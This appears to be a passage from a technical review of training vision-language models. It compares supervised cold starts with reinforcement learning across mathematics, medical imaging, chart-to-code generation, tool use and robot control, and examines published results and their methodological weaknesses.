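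This SFT seems to have been unstable. When the team trained Qwen2-VL-7B on the 25,000 traces, the loss sometimes jumped and the model collapsed, so the team repeated the run until the loss looked normal. The score of 19.8 after GRPO comes from the same model and number of traces. A normal loss is weak evidence that a model is healthy, as the looping checkpoints in *HaPRL* showed. Retesting Chen's checkpoints with a limit of several thousand tokens would take little compute and would show how much of the damage is real.

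### Unequal training

In all three studies, the two-stage models trained on more data than the RL-only models. This hardly matters for Chen's result, because the models with more training did worse, but it matters a great deal for the small gains that Wei and Yu found on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their two-stage models trained for three epochs on about 50,000 worked solutions before starting the same RL as the RL-only models. The gains, 0.6 and 1.0 points, might come from the cold start itself, or any extra training might have produced them. Neither team gave the RL-only model more steps to make up the difference.

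*SPEAR* (2026) avoids part of this problem by dividing one fixed dataset between the stages. It trained Qwen3-4B, a text-only model, on competition mathematics, varying the share of data used for SFT from none to nearly all and using the rest for RL. Results were best with about 30% for SFT and gradually declined with larger shares. So a cold start can help even when every example it uses is taken from RL. However, the RL stage also learned from a teacher's solutions, and equal data doesn't mean equal computation. For a model as strong as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a longer run of ordinary RL might still do just as well as a cold start.

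## Results in medicine, tool use and robotics

The mathematics comparisons asked models for a familiar kind of output, written reasoning followed by a short answer. In medicine, a model may see images from sources that were not in its training data, and so far a cold start has made models worse on such images. Agents and robots have to produce output that the original model rarely or never wrote, such as tool calls or arm movements, and a cold start has often helped with this.

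### Medical images from unfamiliar sources

Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Failure Cascades*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B to answer open-ended questions about medical images, with and without a cold start. The 13,381 training questions come from two radiology collections, VQA-RAD and SLAKE, and one pathology collection, PathVQA. Each question has a written explanation from the MedThink dataset. The in-distribution tests use other questions from the same three collections. The five out-of-distribution tests use figures from research papers (PMC-VQA), radiology images with abnormalities (VQA-Med-2021), tissue images from teaching videos (Quilt-VQA), CT and MRI scans (RadImageNet-VQA) and chest X-rays (MIMIC-Ext-MIMIC-CXR-VQA).

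For the cold start, the team ran three passes of SFT over the questions and their MedThink explanations. The RL stage was either GRPO or the team's own variant, MRPO. In both, GPT-5-mini checks each sentence of the model's reasoning against the MedThink explanation and the known answer, and the share of valid sentences counts towards the reward. When the final answer is wrong, MRPO replaces GRPO's single advantage $A$ with a separate one for each sentence. It makes valid sentences more likely, and for an invalid sentence in position $k$ of $K$ it sets the advantage to

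$$-\exp\left(1-\frac{k-1}{K-1}\right)|A|$$

An error in the first sentence gets a penalty 2.7 times as large as an error in the last. The team chose this design because early errors tended to lead to further errors and a wrong answer.

| Training | Qwen2.5, PathVQA | Qwen2.5, five unfamiliar sets | Qwen3, PathVQA | Qwen3, five unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 22.3 | 21.5 | 25.6 |
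| SFT | 18.8 | 21.9 | 21.3 | 24.9 |
| GRPO | 20.5 | 24.2 | 20.1 | 28.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 22.3 | 22.7 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| MRPO | 21.3 | 25.0 | 20.4 | 28.9 |
| SFT, then MRPO | 23.4 | 23.4 | 26.6 | 25.1 |

On Qwen3, adding a cold start before MRPO lowered the out-of-distribution average by 3.9 points, to slightly below the untrained model's score. Scores fell on all five out-of-distribution sets, by 3.0 to 4.5 points. On Qwen2.5, the average fell by 1.7 points, and the changes were less uniform. Most of the drop came from RadImageNet-VQA and the chest X-rays, while scores on PMC-VQA and VQA-Med-2021 rose slightly. The same pattern appears with GRPO, so the drop isn't specific to MRPO.

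Each result comes from a single training run. The unfamiliar sets contain 6,873 questions, which puts the standard error of a difference at about three-quarters of a point. The loss on Qwen3 is far larger than that, but the loss on Qwen2.5 is only a little over twice the standard error, and a second training run could change it.

### Why PathVQA gained most

With MRPO, the cold start raised Qwen3's in-distribution average from 29.4 to 34.2, but nearly all of the gain came from PathVQA. The score on SLAKE rose by 0.1 points and the score on VQA-RAD fell by one point. PathVQA dominates the average because it has 3,357 of the 4,263 test questions.

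Jung's team attributes the gain on PathVQA to the MedThink explanations, which it says match PathVQA's test questions most closely. PathVQA is also by far the largest of the three source collections, so most of the training examples probably come from it. But neither reason explains why SFT alone left Qwen3's PathVQA score unchanged. GRPO alone didn't raise it either, and only the combination did. Although the team didn't test this, SFT may have introduced PathVQA's way of wording answers and RL may then have reinforced it, since part of the reward measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer.

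After the cold start, Qwen3's score on Quilt-VQA fell from 23.9 to 19.5. Quilt-VQA also covers pathology but takes its questions from another source, so the score should have risen if the cold start had taught the model more pathology. SFT alone had a similar effect on InternVL3-8B, raising its PathVQA score from 23.0 to 26.6 and lowering its Quilt-VQA score from 22.2 to 17.1. Both models seem to have learned one collection's questions and answers rather than pathology.

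The models without a cold start also benefited from the MedThink explanations, because the reward used them. The comparison is therefore fairer than those in mathematics, where only the models with a cold start had access to a teacher's reasoning. Imitating the explanations narrowed the models' abilities, but using them to score the models' own reasoning did not. The comparison covers only one kind of cold start, with explanations that the models hadn't written. A cold start on the models' own correct answers might have done less damage.

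### Turning charts into code

In Jung's experiments, the original models could already produce the required kind of answer. *MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a less ordinary task, in which a model based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B is given a chart and writes Python code to reproduce it. A program runs the code and returns either the resulting chart or an error message, and the model revises its code in response.

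In the cold start, the model learned first from 160,000 charts paired with their code, then from 7,000 two-turn conversations written by the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B, all of which ended in a clear improvement. The RL that followed also had two parts. In the first, the model wrote one draft and several competing revisions of it, and was trained only on the revisions. In the second, it was trained on drafts and revisions together.

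The team then repeated the RL with parts of the cold start missing. Scores are out of 100 and measure how well the chart's type, layout, text and colours match the original:

| Cold start | Draft | Revision | Gain on charts that rendered both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 84.9 | 0.53 |
| Chart–code pairs | 82.3 | 84.8 | 0.02 |
| Chart–code pairs, then conversations | 83.7 | 86.0 | 0.55 |

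Before RL, the 160,000 pairs had raised the draft score from 56.2 to 79.1. After RL, the full cold start added only about one point. RL worked nearly as well without it because the original model already wrote working code for 71.5% of the charts. The reward also gives partial credit for each matching feature, so a group of imperfect charts still includes better and worse attempts to compare.

The chart–code pairs also did some harm. After SFT on them, the model repeated its first code in 81.5% of revisions, compared with 10.9% originally. RL brought this down to 13.1%, but the revisions no longer improved charts that had already rendered. Tang and colleagues attribute this to weak multi-turn ability, which the conversations restored. The cold start had taught half of the task at the expense of the other half. (Even the successful versions gained only about half a point per chart, and each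 result seems to come from one run, so the exact sizes mean little.)

Rewarding the missing behaviour directly can backfire. In another experiment, the team added a small bonus for revisions that scored higher than the draft. The average draft score fell from 81.8 to 66.7, because a bad draft makes the bonus easier to earn.

### Learning to call tools

The strongest case for a cold start comes from *Think, Look, and Revise*, whose system, ReVISE, can call an object detector, a zoom function, an edge detector and a depth estimator. The model has to request a tool in the right format, judge whether the result fits the question, and try again or rely on its own view of the image if it doesn't. Its cold start used about 4,000 dialogues written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and RL used about 50,000 questions. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on two benchmarks, CountBench for counting and CVBench for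 counting and spatial relations:

| Training | CountBench | CVBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| Direct RL | 72.0 | 75.3 |
| SFT | 72.4 | 77.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 74.9 | 83.8 |

On CVBench, the cold start improved the final score by 8.5 points. RL added 2.8 points without the cold start and 5.9 points with it, so each stage made the other more useful. The developers' explanation is that RL works well only once the model can follow the tool protocol consistently.

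The reward makes the protocol matter even more. A correct answer earns an extra point if the reasoning contains the word "re-examine", and a wrong answer loses a point if it does. The reward also depends on drawing accurate boxes around objects. The cold start teaches both behaviours, while a model trained only with RL has to learn them from the prompt and its own attempts.

This explanation is plausible, but the developers don't report how often the model without a cold start made valid tool calls. Another of their results complicates it, because SFT on tool-free data brought the same 3B model to 82.8 on CVBench (or 81.4, if one averages the four component scores in the paper), close to the full ReVISE system's 83.8. Much of the improvement on CVBench may therefore not need tools. Across all nine benchmarks, ReVISE has a clearer lead, averaging 67.9 against 63.1 for the tool-free version.

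### Asking for a sharper image

*VisionThink* trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to use a tool without any SFT. The model first gets a shrunken image that takes up a quarter of the usual visual tokens, and can then answer or request the full image. The developers avoided a cold start because the one they tried had weakened the model on general questions.

They needed the untrained model to make some requests from the start, so they compared several prompts and chose the tool-calling prompt that Qwen's developers recommend. This prompt served the same purpose as the 4,000 dialogues used for ReVISE, though learning one kind of request is far easier than learning to use four tools and a routine for questioning their results.

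Training the model to request the full image only when needed took more work. Without a penalty, it learned to request the full image every time. When the developers deducted 0.1 from correct answers that had used the full image, the model stopped requesting it, because it could sometimes guess correctly from the small, blurred image. The developers then made the penalty depend on the correct answers in each group of rollouts. If fewer than a fifth of those came from the small image, they deducted 0.1 for answering directly. Otherwise, they deducted 0.1 for requesting the full image.

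The final model scored 67.1 on MMVet, up from 61.6. Its score on MMBench, a general test, fell from 82.6 to 80.0, so skipping the cold start didn't preserve every old skill. Tool use can also decline during RL, as it did in VepAgent, so a prompt that works at the start may not be enough to sustain it.

### How much breadth a cold start costs

The four models in *HaPRL* search large images by cropping them over several turns. None could reliably write the crop commands on its own, so all began with a cold start. The paper then compares plain RL, which rewards correct answers, with its own method, which also scores the search. A judge model does this scoring by comparing the crops with a record of how a person searched the same image. The model in training never sees that record, which serves only to score its attempts, as the MedThink explanations do in Jung's RL runs.

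| Model | Original | After cold start | After plain RL | After RL with search scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 40.1 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.0 | 35.6 | 44.3 | 50.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 40.2 | 37.2 | 42.9 | 45.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 42.1 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 47.8 |

The cold start lowered scores by 3.0 to 8.7 points, and plain RL did not make up the loss on two of the four models. The original models answered in one step without tools, so the drop includes both any loss of ability and the effect of using a new tool badly.

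Most of the largest drop in score was avoidable. The main cold start made five passes over the 6,057 filtered traces. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the developers also tried two passes over all 7,267 traces and excluded turns after the sixth from the training loss. This version scored 39.8 after the cold start, almost the same as the original model. Plain RL then raised the score to 43.2, and RL with search scores raised it to 49.0. The two recipes differ in several ways, so the number of passes may not be the only cause, but Aphale and Liu's results on overtraining make it the obvious one to suspect. The SFT loss was a poor guide to looping in this project, so it would not have revealed the problem.

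*HaPRL* also reports that plain RL made Qwen3-VL-4B worse at searching on the hardest questions, even though its accuracy on them rose from 6.6% to 8.5%. The claim is reasonable, because plain RL gives a lucky guess full credit. But the evidence is very weak, because the judge scored the search only when the answer was correct, and those percentages match just 7 and 9 correct answers out of 106.

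ReVISE's 3B model lost breadth in another way, falling from 61.2 to 55.4 on MathVista and from 49.0 to 47.3 on MMMU. The developers then added 1,000 mathematics and science dialogues to the cold-start data and 10,000 questions on the same subjects to the RL data. The scores recovered to 59.7 on MathVista and 49.0 on MMMU, while the CVBench score stayed at 84. Because both stages changed at once, the result doesn't show which one caused the loss, but it suggests that narrow data contributed more to it than the tool protocol did.

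### When a new output format justifies the cost

Whether a model needs a cold start before RL depends on how often the original model, with a good prompt, completes the whole exchange and earns a reward. How strange the format looks to a person is a poor guide to this. The rate was high enough for chart code and for *VisionThink*'s image requests, but it was zero for EmbodyAgent's untrained model.

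Long exchanges are harder because the success rates of the individual turns multiply. Suppose a task takes four turns. If the model gets each turn right half the time, it completes about 6% of exchanges, and about 40% of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one success. If it gets each turn right 30% of the time, it completes fewer than 1% of exchanges, and only about 6% of groups contain a success. A modest improvement per turn can therefore make a very large difference to RL, and a few thousand demonstrations may be enough to produce that improvement. Partial credit for intermediate steps would also help, but it risks rewarding the wrong behaviour.

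A developer can measure this rate on a few hundred questions before choosing a training method. If the model already succeeds fairly often, the medical results are a good reason to start with RL, especially when the finished model will be used on images from unfamiliar sources. If it almost never succeeds, a cold start is worth some loss of breadth, which the developer can limit by making fewer passes over the cold-start data and including some general examples.

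This rule is an inference from projects that used different models, data and tests. None of them made the required answer format progressively harder to follow while keeping the questions and everything else fixed. Tang's team also tested its cold starts only on charts, so it is unknown how much its cold start weakened other skills, if at all.

### Robot movements

Prompting cannot give a robot model a skill it lacks. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a model that controls robot arms and plans routes through buildings. It combines Qwen3.5-4B, a vision-language model, with an action decoder of about 1.15 billion parameters that outputs movements as lists of numbers, such as joint positions and how far the gripper is open. The decoder starts with random weights, so before training it has practically no chance of picking up a cup.

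The first three of the four training stages use imitation. The decoder first learns to produce movements from written instructions without images. The whole model then trains with images, and SFT adapts it to particular tasks and robots. In the last stage, RL rewards the model for completing tasks.

The decoder learns by a method called flow matching, which differs from the token-by-token imitation in a usual cold start. Training mixes a recorded movement $Y_0$ with random noise $Y_1$:

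$$Y_\tau=(1-\tau)Y_0+\tau Y_1$$

Here $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the share of noise. The decoder receives the mixture and learns to predict $Y_1-Y_0$, the direction from the movement to the noise. To produce a movement, it starts from pure noise and takes a few steps in the opposite direction. The developers also keep training the model on ordinary image and text data to preserve its visual and reasoning abilities, much as ReVISE mixed in mathematics and science.

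*Qwen-VLA* reports 97.9% success on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and an average of 76.9% in out-of-distribution tests on real ALOHA robots. The model succeeded 26.6% of the time on DOMINO, a benchmark with moving objects that it had not been trained on. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a high score on one kind of robot test is a poor predictor of performance on another.

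Scores like these reflect all of a model's training. Measuring what RL adds requires comparing the same model before and after RL, with enough attempts to detect a small gain. At a success rate near 26.6%, each version would need about 15,000 independent attempts to distinguish a one-point difference from chance at the usual 95% level, and about 1,700 for a three-point difference. A simulator can run that many, but a physical robot hardly can. Even then, the result would apply only to those two checkpoints, and repeating the training could change it.

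Chu and colleagues' street navigation task gives better-controlled evidence about acting in an environment, but their model only had to choose among a few written moves and didn't have to learn a new kind of output.

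## Supervised stages that contain no images

Since mid-2025, several developers have left images out of the cold start for vision-language models and used text-only problems and worked solutions instead. Some of the resulting models beat models whose cold start did contain images, including on visual tests. A text-only teacher such as DeepSeek-R1 can also work on these problems directly, without relying on image captions.

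### Text traces against image traces

In *ReVisual-R1*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on samples of 40,000 examples from existing collections, some with images (Vision-R1 and R1-OneVision) and some with only text (DeepMath and OpenR1-Math). They tested the models on two visual mathematics benchmarks and two text ones. The text collections produced large gains on both kinds of benchmark, while the image collections produced small ones.

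The collections also differ in difficulty, though. The team gave a separate reasoning model, Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro-vision, a sample of 100 questions from Vision-R1 and DeepMath. Its answers averaged 821 tokens on the Vision-R1 questions, of which it solved 96%, and 8,208 tokens on the DeepMath questions, of which it solved 75%. The experiment therefore compared easier questions with images to harder questions without them. The team concludes that the image collections may be too simple, which is a much narrower claim than saying that images do harm.

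For the full model, the team collected about 283,000 difficult text problems with reasoning traces and trained on them for five epochs. They then ran RL on image questions, followed by RL on text questions with the visual encoder frozen. The last column averages six visual benchmarks.

| Training so far | MathVerse, vision-only | MathVision | MathVista | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 26.6 | 68.2 | 34.4 |
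| Text cold start | 51.9 | 47.9 | 70.5 | 47.1 |
| Then image RL | 50.9 | 47.6 | 71.9 | 47.7 |
| Then text RL | 53.6 | 48.8 | 73.1 | 49.6 |

The text cold start accounts for 12.7 of the 15.2 points gained. After that stage alone, the model had a higher average than the other six 7B reasoning models in the paper's comparison, the best of which averaged 42.5. The gain is very uneven, with 21 points on MathVision and only two on MathVista.

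Image RL added just 0.6 points, and the gain depended on the algorithm. With plain GRPO, the average fell to 45.1, below the cold start. The team's own variant, prioritized advantage distillation, discards rollouts with near-zero advantages and samples the rest using a softmax over the size of their advantages. DAPO, which also handles groups that provide no learning signal, reached 46.1.

The order of the RL stages mattered too. Text RL straight after the cold start lowered the average from 47.1 to 44.9, and image RL then raised it only to 45.5. Mixing both kinds of question in one stage gave 47.6. The team argues that image RL has to connect the reasoning to what the model sees before text RL can refine it. That may be right, but the differences are small, and the team seems to have run each order only once and says it has no theory of why the stages work.

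Every run in this comparison began with the text cold start, so the experiment shows that text is a good starting point, but not that it is better than using an image cold start or no cold start before the same RL.

### Phrases about looking

*Open Vision Reasoner* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used the same model and far more text. In the cold start, the model was trained for five passes over about 2 million examples with answers from DeepSeek-R1. This was followed by 900 iterations of proximal policy optimisation on about 300,000 questions, some with images and some without. Scores rose from 25.5 to 51.8 on MathVision and from 6.7 to 63.5 on AIME 2024.

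The team wanted to know how habits learned in text turn into habits for images. It paired four known habits of text reasoning with visual versions:

| Habit in text | Visual version | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | Visual reflection | Returns to the image after noticing a possible mistake |
| Verification | Visual verification | Checks an intermediate conclusion against the image before going on |
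| Subgoal setting | Divide-and-conquer | Splits the picture into parts and takes them in turn |
| Backward chaining | Goal-driven visual tracing | Starts from the conclusion it wants and looks for evidence in the image |

GPT-4o counted each habit in the model's answers to MathVision questions. The team defined the transfer rate as the rate of a habit's visual version divided by the rate of its text version. For backtracking, the transfer rate rose from 2.5% to 17.3% over training. Backtracking in text also became more common, so visual reflection must have grown faster. For verification, the transfer rate stayed near zero, although verification in text also became more common.

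Visual reflection appeared almost as soon as the cold start began, before the model had trained on any new images. The team traces this to DeepSeek-R1, whose solutions to text problems contain phrases such as "let me visualize". During RL, visual reflection first became rarer and then more common than ever. The team interprets this to mean that the model copies every habit during the cold start and RL keeps the useful ones. These changes in frequency are consistent with that interpretation, but they can't show that visual reflection caused the answers to improve.

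These counts record only what the model writes. The sample prompt in the paper gives GPT-4o the question and the reasoning, so a sentence about checking the image looks the same whether or not the model used the image. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to choose among five plots of the whole-number pairs whose product is 12. It lists the six pairs correctly, writes "Not sure" about one of the plots, and chooses the first by assuming that it contains all six points. The answer is right, but the reasoning gives little sign that the model could read the plots.

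### The cost in perception

On tests that need more looking than reasoning, the text cold start did some damage:

| Test | Original | After text cold start | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 69.3 | 63.1 | 65.5 |
| POPE (is an object present?) | 86.1 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| BLINK (basic perception) | 53.7 | 51.5 | 54.1 |
| MMVet (open-ended questions) | 63.9 | 61.8 | 63.6 |
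| MMStar (general) | 62.1 | 62.4 | 62.7 |
| HallusionBench (misleading images) | 49.0 | 55.0 | 53.6 |

RL recovered most or all of the performance lost on BLINK and MMVet, but less than half of that lost on RealWorldQA and POPE. Open Vision Reasoner suggests adding images to the cold start, or putting the reasoning text into pre-training instead.

The missing images may not have caused the loss, because the same model scored only slightly better on RealWorldQA (64.4) after Yu's team fine-tuned it on traces with images. Long reasoning traces of any kind may make a model less likely to give the short, direct answers that suit such tests.

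The team also studied RL on counting and on reading text in images. Rewards rose, but answers did not get longer the way they had on reasoning problems. The team suspects that the model lacks some basic visual habits that longer reasoning could build on.

### Zero-vision SFT in Kimi K2.5

By February 2026, the approach had been applied to a model with a trillion parameters. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a supervised stage for an agent that works with images, called zero-vision SFT because all of its data is text. The answers come from earlier Kimi models and in-house expert models, with human annotation and several rounds of checking, and emphasise multi-step reasoning and precise tool calls. The report doesn't give the number of examples.

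As with other tool-using models, RL needed some tool calls to start from. Developers usually write demonstrations, but these tend to cover simple diagrams and a few operations, such as cropping, rotating and flipping. The Kimi Team instead had the model manipulate images by writing Python code. For example, a program can estimate the size of an object by turning the picture into black and white and counting the pixels. Text data contains plenty of code, and a model that can program can put together operations that no demonstration contained.

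In preliminary experiments, adding visual demonstrations to text-only SFT led to "much worse performance" on visual agent tasks. The team suggests that its visual data wasn't good enough. It gives no scores for this comparison and doesn't describe the data, so the result is weak evidence about visual demonstrations beyond that set.

Text alone wasn't enough either, because the model sometimes ignored the image after zero-vision SFT. The team corrected this with RL on tasks that require the image: locating and counting objects, reading charts and documents, and solving science problems filtered to need the picture. Scores on four visual benchmarks kept rising during RL. The team also used successful answers from this stage for further fine-tuning, so the finished model did learn from image-based traces, though it had generated them itself.

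Visual RL also raised scores on tests without images:

| Text benchmark | Before visual RL | After visual RL |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| LongBench v2 | 56.7 | 58.9 |

Yu's team likewise raised a smaller model's text scores by training it on image questions. The Kimi Team thinks its model became better calibrated on questions that involve extracting structured information. But it doesn't report results for a model trained with the same amount of computation on text RL, and more RL of any kind might have had the same effect. The gain on GPQA-Diamond amounts to only about four of the benchmark's 198 questions.

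### Replacing the visual stage at a matched budget

In *Mage-VL*, Microsoft researchers Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the Kimi idea quantitatively by training two models from scratch on an open dataset. The standard model learned from image–text data, then from visual instructions, and then by RL on the OpenMMReasoner questions. The other model skipped the visual instructions and went straight from the first stage to the same RL. Its first stage also included mathematics and code problems in text form, with a token budget equivalent to that of the visual instructions they replaced.

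| Benchmarks | Text route, before RL | Text route, after RL | Visual route, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (9) | 31.6 | 41.3 | 33.4 |
| Reading and charts (4) | 55.4 | 59.4 | 49.9 |
| General questions (9) | 61.3 | 64.4 | 63.7 |
| Diagrams and counting (2) | 52.0 | 56.9 | 50.5 |
| All 24 | 48.4 | 54.3 | 49.0 |

The text route did better on 19 of the 24 benchmarks and reached its best checkpoint in about half as many RL steps (2,175, compared with 4,415 for the visual route). The budgets were matched, so the text route's advantage did not come from having more supervised data.

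The two models were trained on equal numbers of tokens, but one was trained on reasoning in mathematics and code and the other on standard visual instructions. More than half of the total advantage comes from the nine reasoning benchmarks, where practice at reasoning would be expected to help. A visual stage made of equally demanding problems might have done as well. Another fifth of the advantage comes from the chart description test in CharXiv, where the visual route scored 47.2 and the text route 72.1 before any RL. A gap that size could easily reflect how the model words its answers.

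The visual route's scores before RL are also missing, so readers cannot tell whether text made RL more effective or just gave it a better starting point.

The text route's worst result was on RealWorldQA, where it finished seven points behind. RL lowered its score from 59.1 to 55.7, whereas in Open Vision Reasoner RL had raised the RealWorldQA score. Results from two separate projects thus suggest that text-based training is weak on questions about ordinary scenes.

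The "text" stage in this experiment still contained images, because the team mixed the text problems into image–text training. This was also a side experiment, and the released Mage-VL model had neither this stage nor RL. Yang and colleagues list combining the two as future work.

### Text from start to finish

In all these projects, the model met images again during RL. Bousselham, Kuehne and Schmid (2025), in *VOLD*, left them out of both stages. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with its visual encoder frozen, first on solutions by the text-only model Qwen3-8B and then by GRPO on text mathematics. During RL, the teacher also graded the student's answers token by token. Training lowers

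$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\right]$$

where $h_t$ is the question plus everything the student has written so far, and $\beta=0.1$ sets the weight of the teacher's opinion. The second term compares the two models' predictions at every token. The method is called on-policy distillation, because the student writes the text and the teacher only comments on it.

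The table shows averages over the paper's eight visual benchmarks. For the cold start, some runs used existing DeepSeek-R1 traces filtered for correct answers, while others used unchecked traces from the Qwen3 teacher.

| Training, all on text | Average of eight |
|---|---|
| None | 37.9 |
| SFT on R1 traces | 37.0 |
| RL only | 38.8 |
| SFT on R1 traces, then RL | 40.8 |
| SFT on R1 traces, then RL with teacher | 40.8 |
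| SFT on teacher's traces | 33.7 |
| SFT on teacher's traces, then RL | 39.1 |
| SFT on teacher's traces, then RL with teacher | 42.8 |

The first four rows give the complete comparison that ReVisual-R1 lacks. SFT alone lowered the average by about one point, RL alone raised it by about one, and the two together raised it by three. Vision-R1 showed the same pattern with images.

The teacher's feedback helped only when the student had first learned to generate text like that teacher's. It added nothing after SFT on R1's traces. Bousselham and colleagues explain that a teacher's predictions are uninformative when the student's text is unlike what the teacher would generate.

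VOLD shows that training on text has limits. The model's score on MMStar, a general test, fell slightly from 55.9 to 55.2, and its MathVision score rose by only six points, to 28.0. ReVisual-R1's 3B version, which started from the same model, reached 46.0 on MathVision.

### Better traces, earlier training or more attention to the image

Neither of those two 3B models had images in its cold start, so images at that stage can't explain the gap between them. ReVisual-R1 also had image RL, but in the 7B version that stage left the MathVision score unchanged. The traces are a more likely cause. ReVisual-R1 selected problems for difficulty and allowed sequences of up to 32,768 tokens. VOLD dropped every trace longer than 8,192 tokens, which is about the average length of Doubao's answers to DeepMath questions, so it probably lost many of the hardest problems. After SFT, the model trained on VOLD's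 unchecked traces also scored more than three points lower than the one trained on checked traces. This favours the simplest explanation, that text works well because the best reasoning data happens to be text.

Some of the gain on MathVision may come from overlap between the benchmark and the training text. MathVision takes its problems from mathematics competitions, as do several of the text collections, so a model could have already seen some of the same problems in words. This overlap wouldn't explain the 14-point gain from ReVisual-R1's cold start on LogicVista, which tests logic puzzles.

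The Kimi Team offers a second explanation. K2.5 had trained on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images before SFT, so it may already have represented a pictured triangle and a described one in much the same way. Anything it learned about one would then apply to the other. Some link between pictures and words must exist, since a model without one would gain nothing visual from text. But the link doesn't seem to need training on Kimi's scale, since Qwen2.5-VL-3B also improved and the Mage-VL experiment used a small open dataset. A proper test of the explanation would vary the amount of joint pre-training and then apply the same text cold start. The Kimi Team varied when images entered pre-training and found that early was better, but it doesn't report zero-vision SFT on those versions.

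A third explanation comes from Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow to Panoramic Vision*, who argue that a text cold start makes a model pay more attention to the image. Attention here is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much one token draws on another. Their visual attention score is the average, over all layers, attention heads and tokens $i$ of the user's question, of

$$\frac{\sum_{j\in V}A_{ij}}{\sum_{j\in S}A_{ij}}$$

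where $A_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, $V$ is the set of image tokens, and $S$ is the set of tokens in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start. Across ten 7B models, the score correlated with accuracy on visual mathematics at 0.96. Models with a text cold start, such as ReVisual-R1 and Open Vision Reasoner, scored high. R1-OneVision, with an image cold start, scored about the same as the original Qwen model.

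The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Six of the ten models are pairs of checkpoints from three projects, so they aren't independent. Two of the low scorers, ThinkLite-VL and MM-Eureka, are known for RL rather than an image cold start, so R1-OneVision is the main evidence against image traces. The score can also rise because the model attends less to the system prompt, even if its attention to the image doesn't change. The score is defined over the question's tokens and excludes the reasoning that follows.

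Luo and colleagues also changed the attention directly, without any training, by strengthening the signal from image tokens and weakening that from the system prompt while the model answered. Accuracy rose by one to two points in three models, which is better evidence that attention matters. The gain is a small fraction of the 12.7 points from ReVisual-R1's cold start, but a crude adjustment to every layer may miss most of what training can do.

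They then built a cold start with images, designed to keep the model's attention on the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro described each picture, a large Qwen model reasoned from the description, and a smaller one inserted reminders such as "look back at the triangle". Two extra loss terms rewarded attention to the image and penalised attention to the system prompt. Finally, they applied RL with a bonus for attention to the image in correct answers.

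| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after | Visual attention score | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.5 | 49.1 |
| SFT on the new traces | 10.1 | 51.0 |
| SFT with attention losses | 13.8 | 52.6 |
| RL with attention bonus | 18.9 | 56.1 |

So an image cold start can raise both attention and accuracy. Training the same model on each of three earlier image datasets lowered the average to between 44.6 and 48.1. The new traces came from stronger models, so the reminders may not account for all of the improvement. The last row doesn't isolate the effect of the attention bonus either, because there was no run with ordinary RL.

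The finished attention-guided model is also the best evidence against attention as the main explanation. Its attention score of 18.9 puts it in the same top band as Open Vision Reasoner, yet it solves 37.4% of MathVision problems compared with Open Vision Reasoner's 51.8%. ReVisual-R1 is in the middle band for attention and solves 48.8%. The two models with higher MathVision scores were trained on hundreds of thousands or millions of text solutions, while the attention-guided model was trained on 30,600 image traces.

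## Replacing, reordering or skipping the supervised stage

SFT comes before RL in the usual recipe, so it is hard to separate the effect of SFT from the effect of its position. Some developers have therefore mixed SFT into RL, moved it to the end or replaced it with another kind of training. Others have applied RL to a model that has had no SFT, not even the instruction tuning that most models get before release.

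### Five ways of combining SFT and RL

In July 2025, researchers at Huawei and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology compared five ways of combining supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-VL-7B in *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*. All five used the same 34,000 image questions. To get reasoning traces for these questions, the team first fine-tuned the 7B model on 1,000 text problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned model then answered each image question eight times, and the team kept the shortest correct answer.

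- **Two-stage:** SFT on the traces, then GRPO.
- **Interleaved:** GRPO, except that the model imitates the trace when all its rollouts for a question fail.
- **Progressive:** on questions that the model always fails, it gets the whole trace early in training, later only the opening, and finally nothing. It imitates the part it gets and learns the rest by RL.
- **Data mixing:** an RL-trained model answers the questions. SFT then uses its 230,000 correct answers, plus about 13,000 long traces for questions it never solved.
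- **Model merging:** a weighted average of the weights of the SFT model and the RL model, with no further training. The best mixture was a quarter SFT.

| Training | Average | MMStar | MMMU | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 63.2 | 53.5 | 66.4 | 42.3 | 26.1 |
| SFT | 51.4 | 60.8 | 53.6 | 65.6 | 47.2 | 29.7 |
| RL | 55.1 | 66.5 | 55.1 | 72.6 | 52.1 | 29.0 |
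| Two-stage | 51.4 | 60.9 | 53.0 | 66.6 | 47.1 | 29.3 |
| Interleaved | 53.6 | 64.3 | 54.1 | 71.8 | 48.7 | 29.2 |
| Progressive | 54.9 | 65.9 | 55.5 | 72.4 | 51.0 | 29.8 |
| Data mixing | 54.0 | 62.7 | 55.1 | 72.0 | 51.2 | 29.2 |
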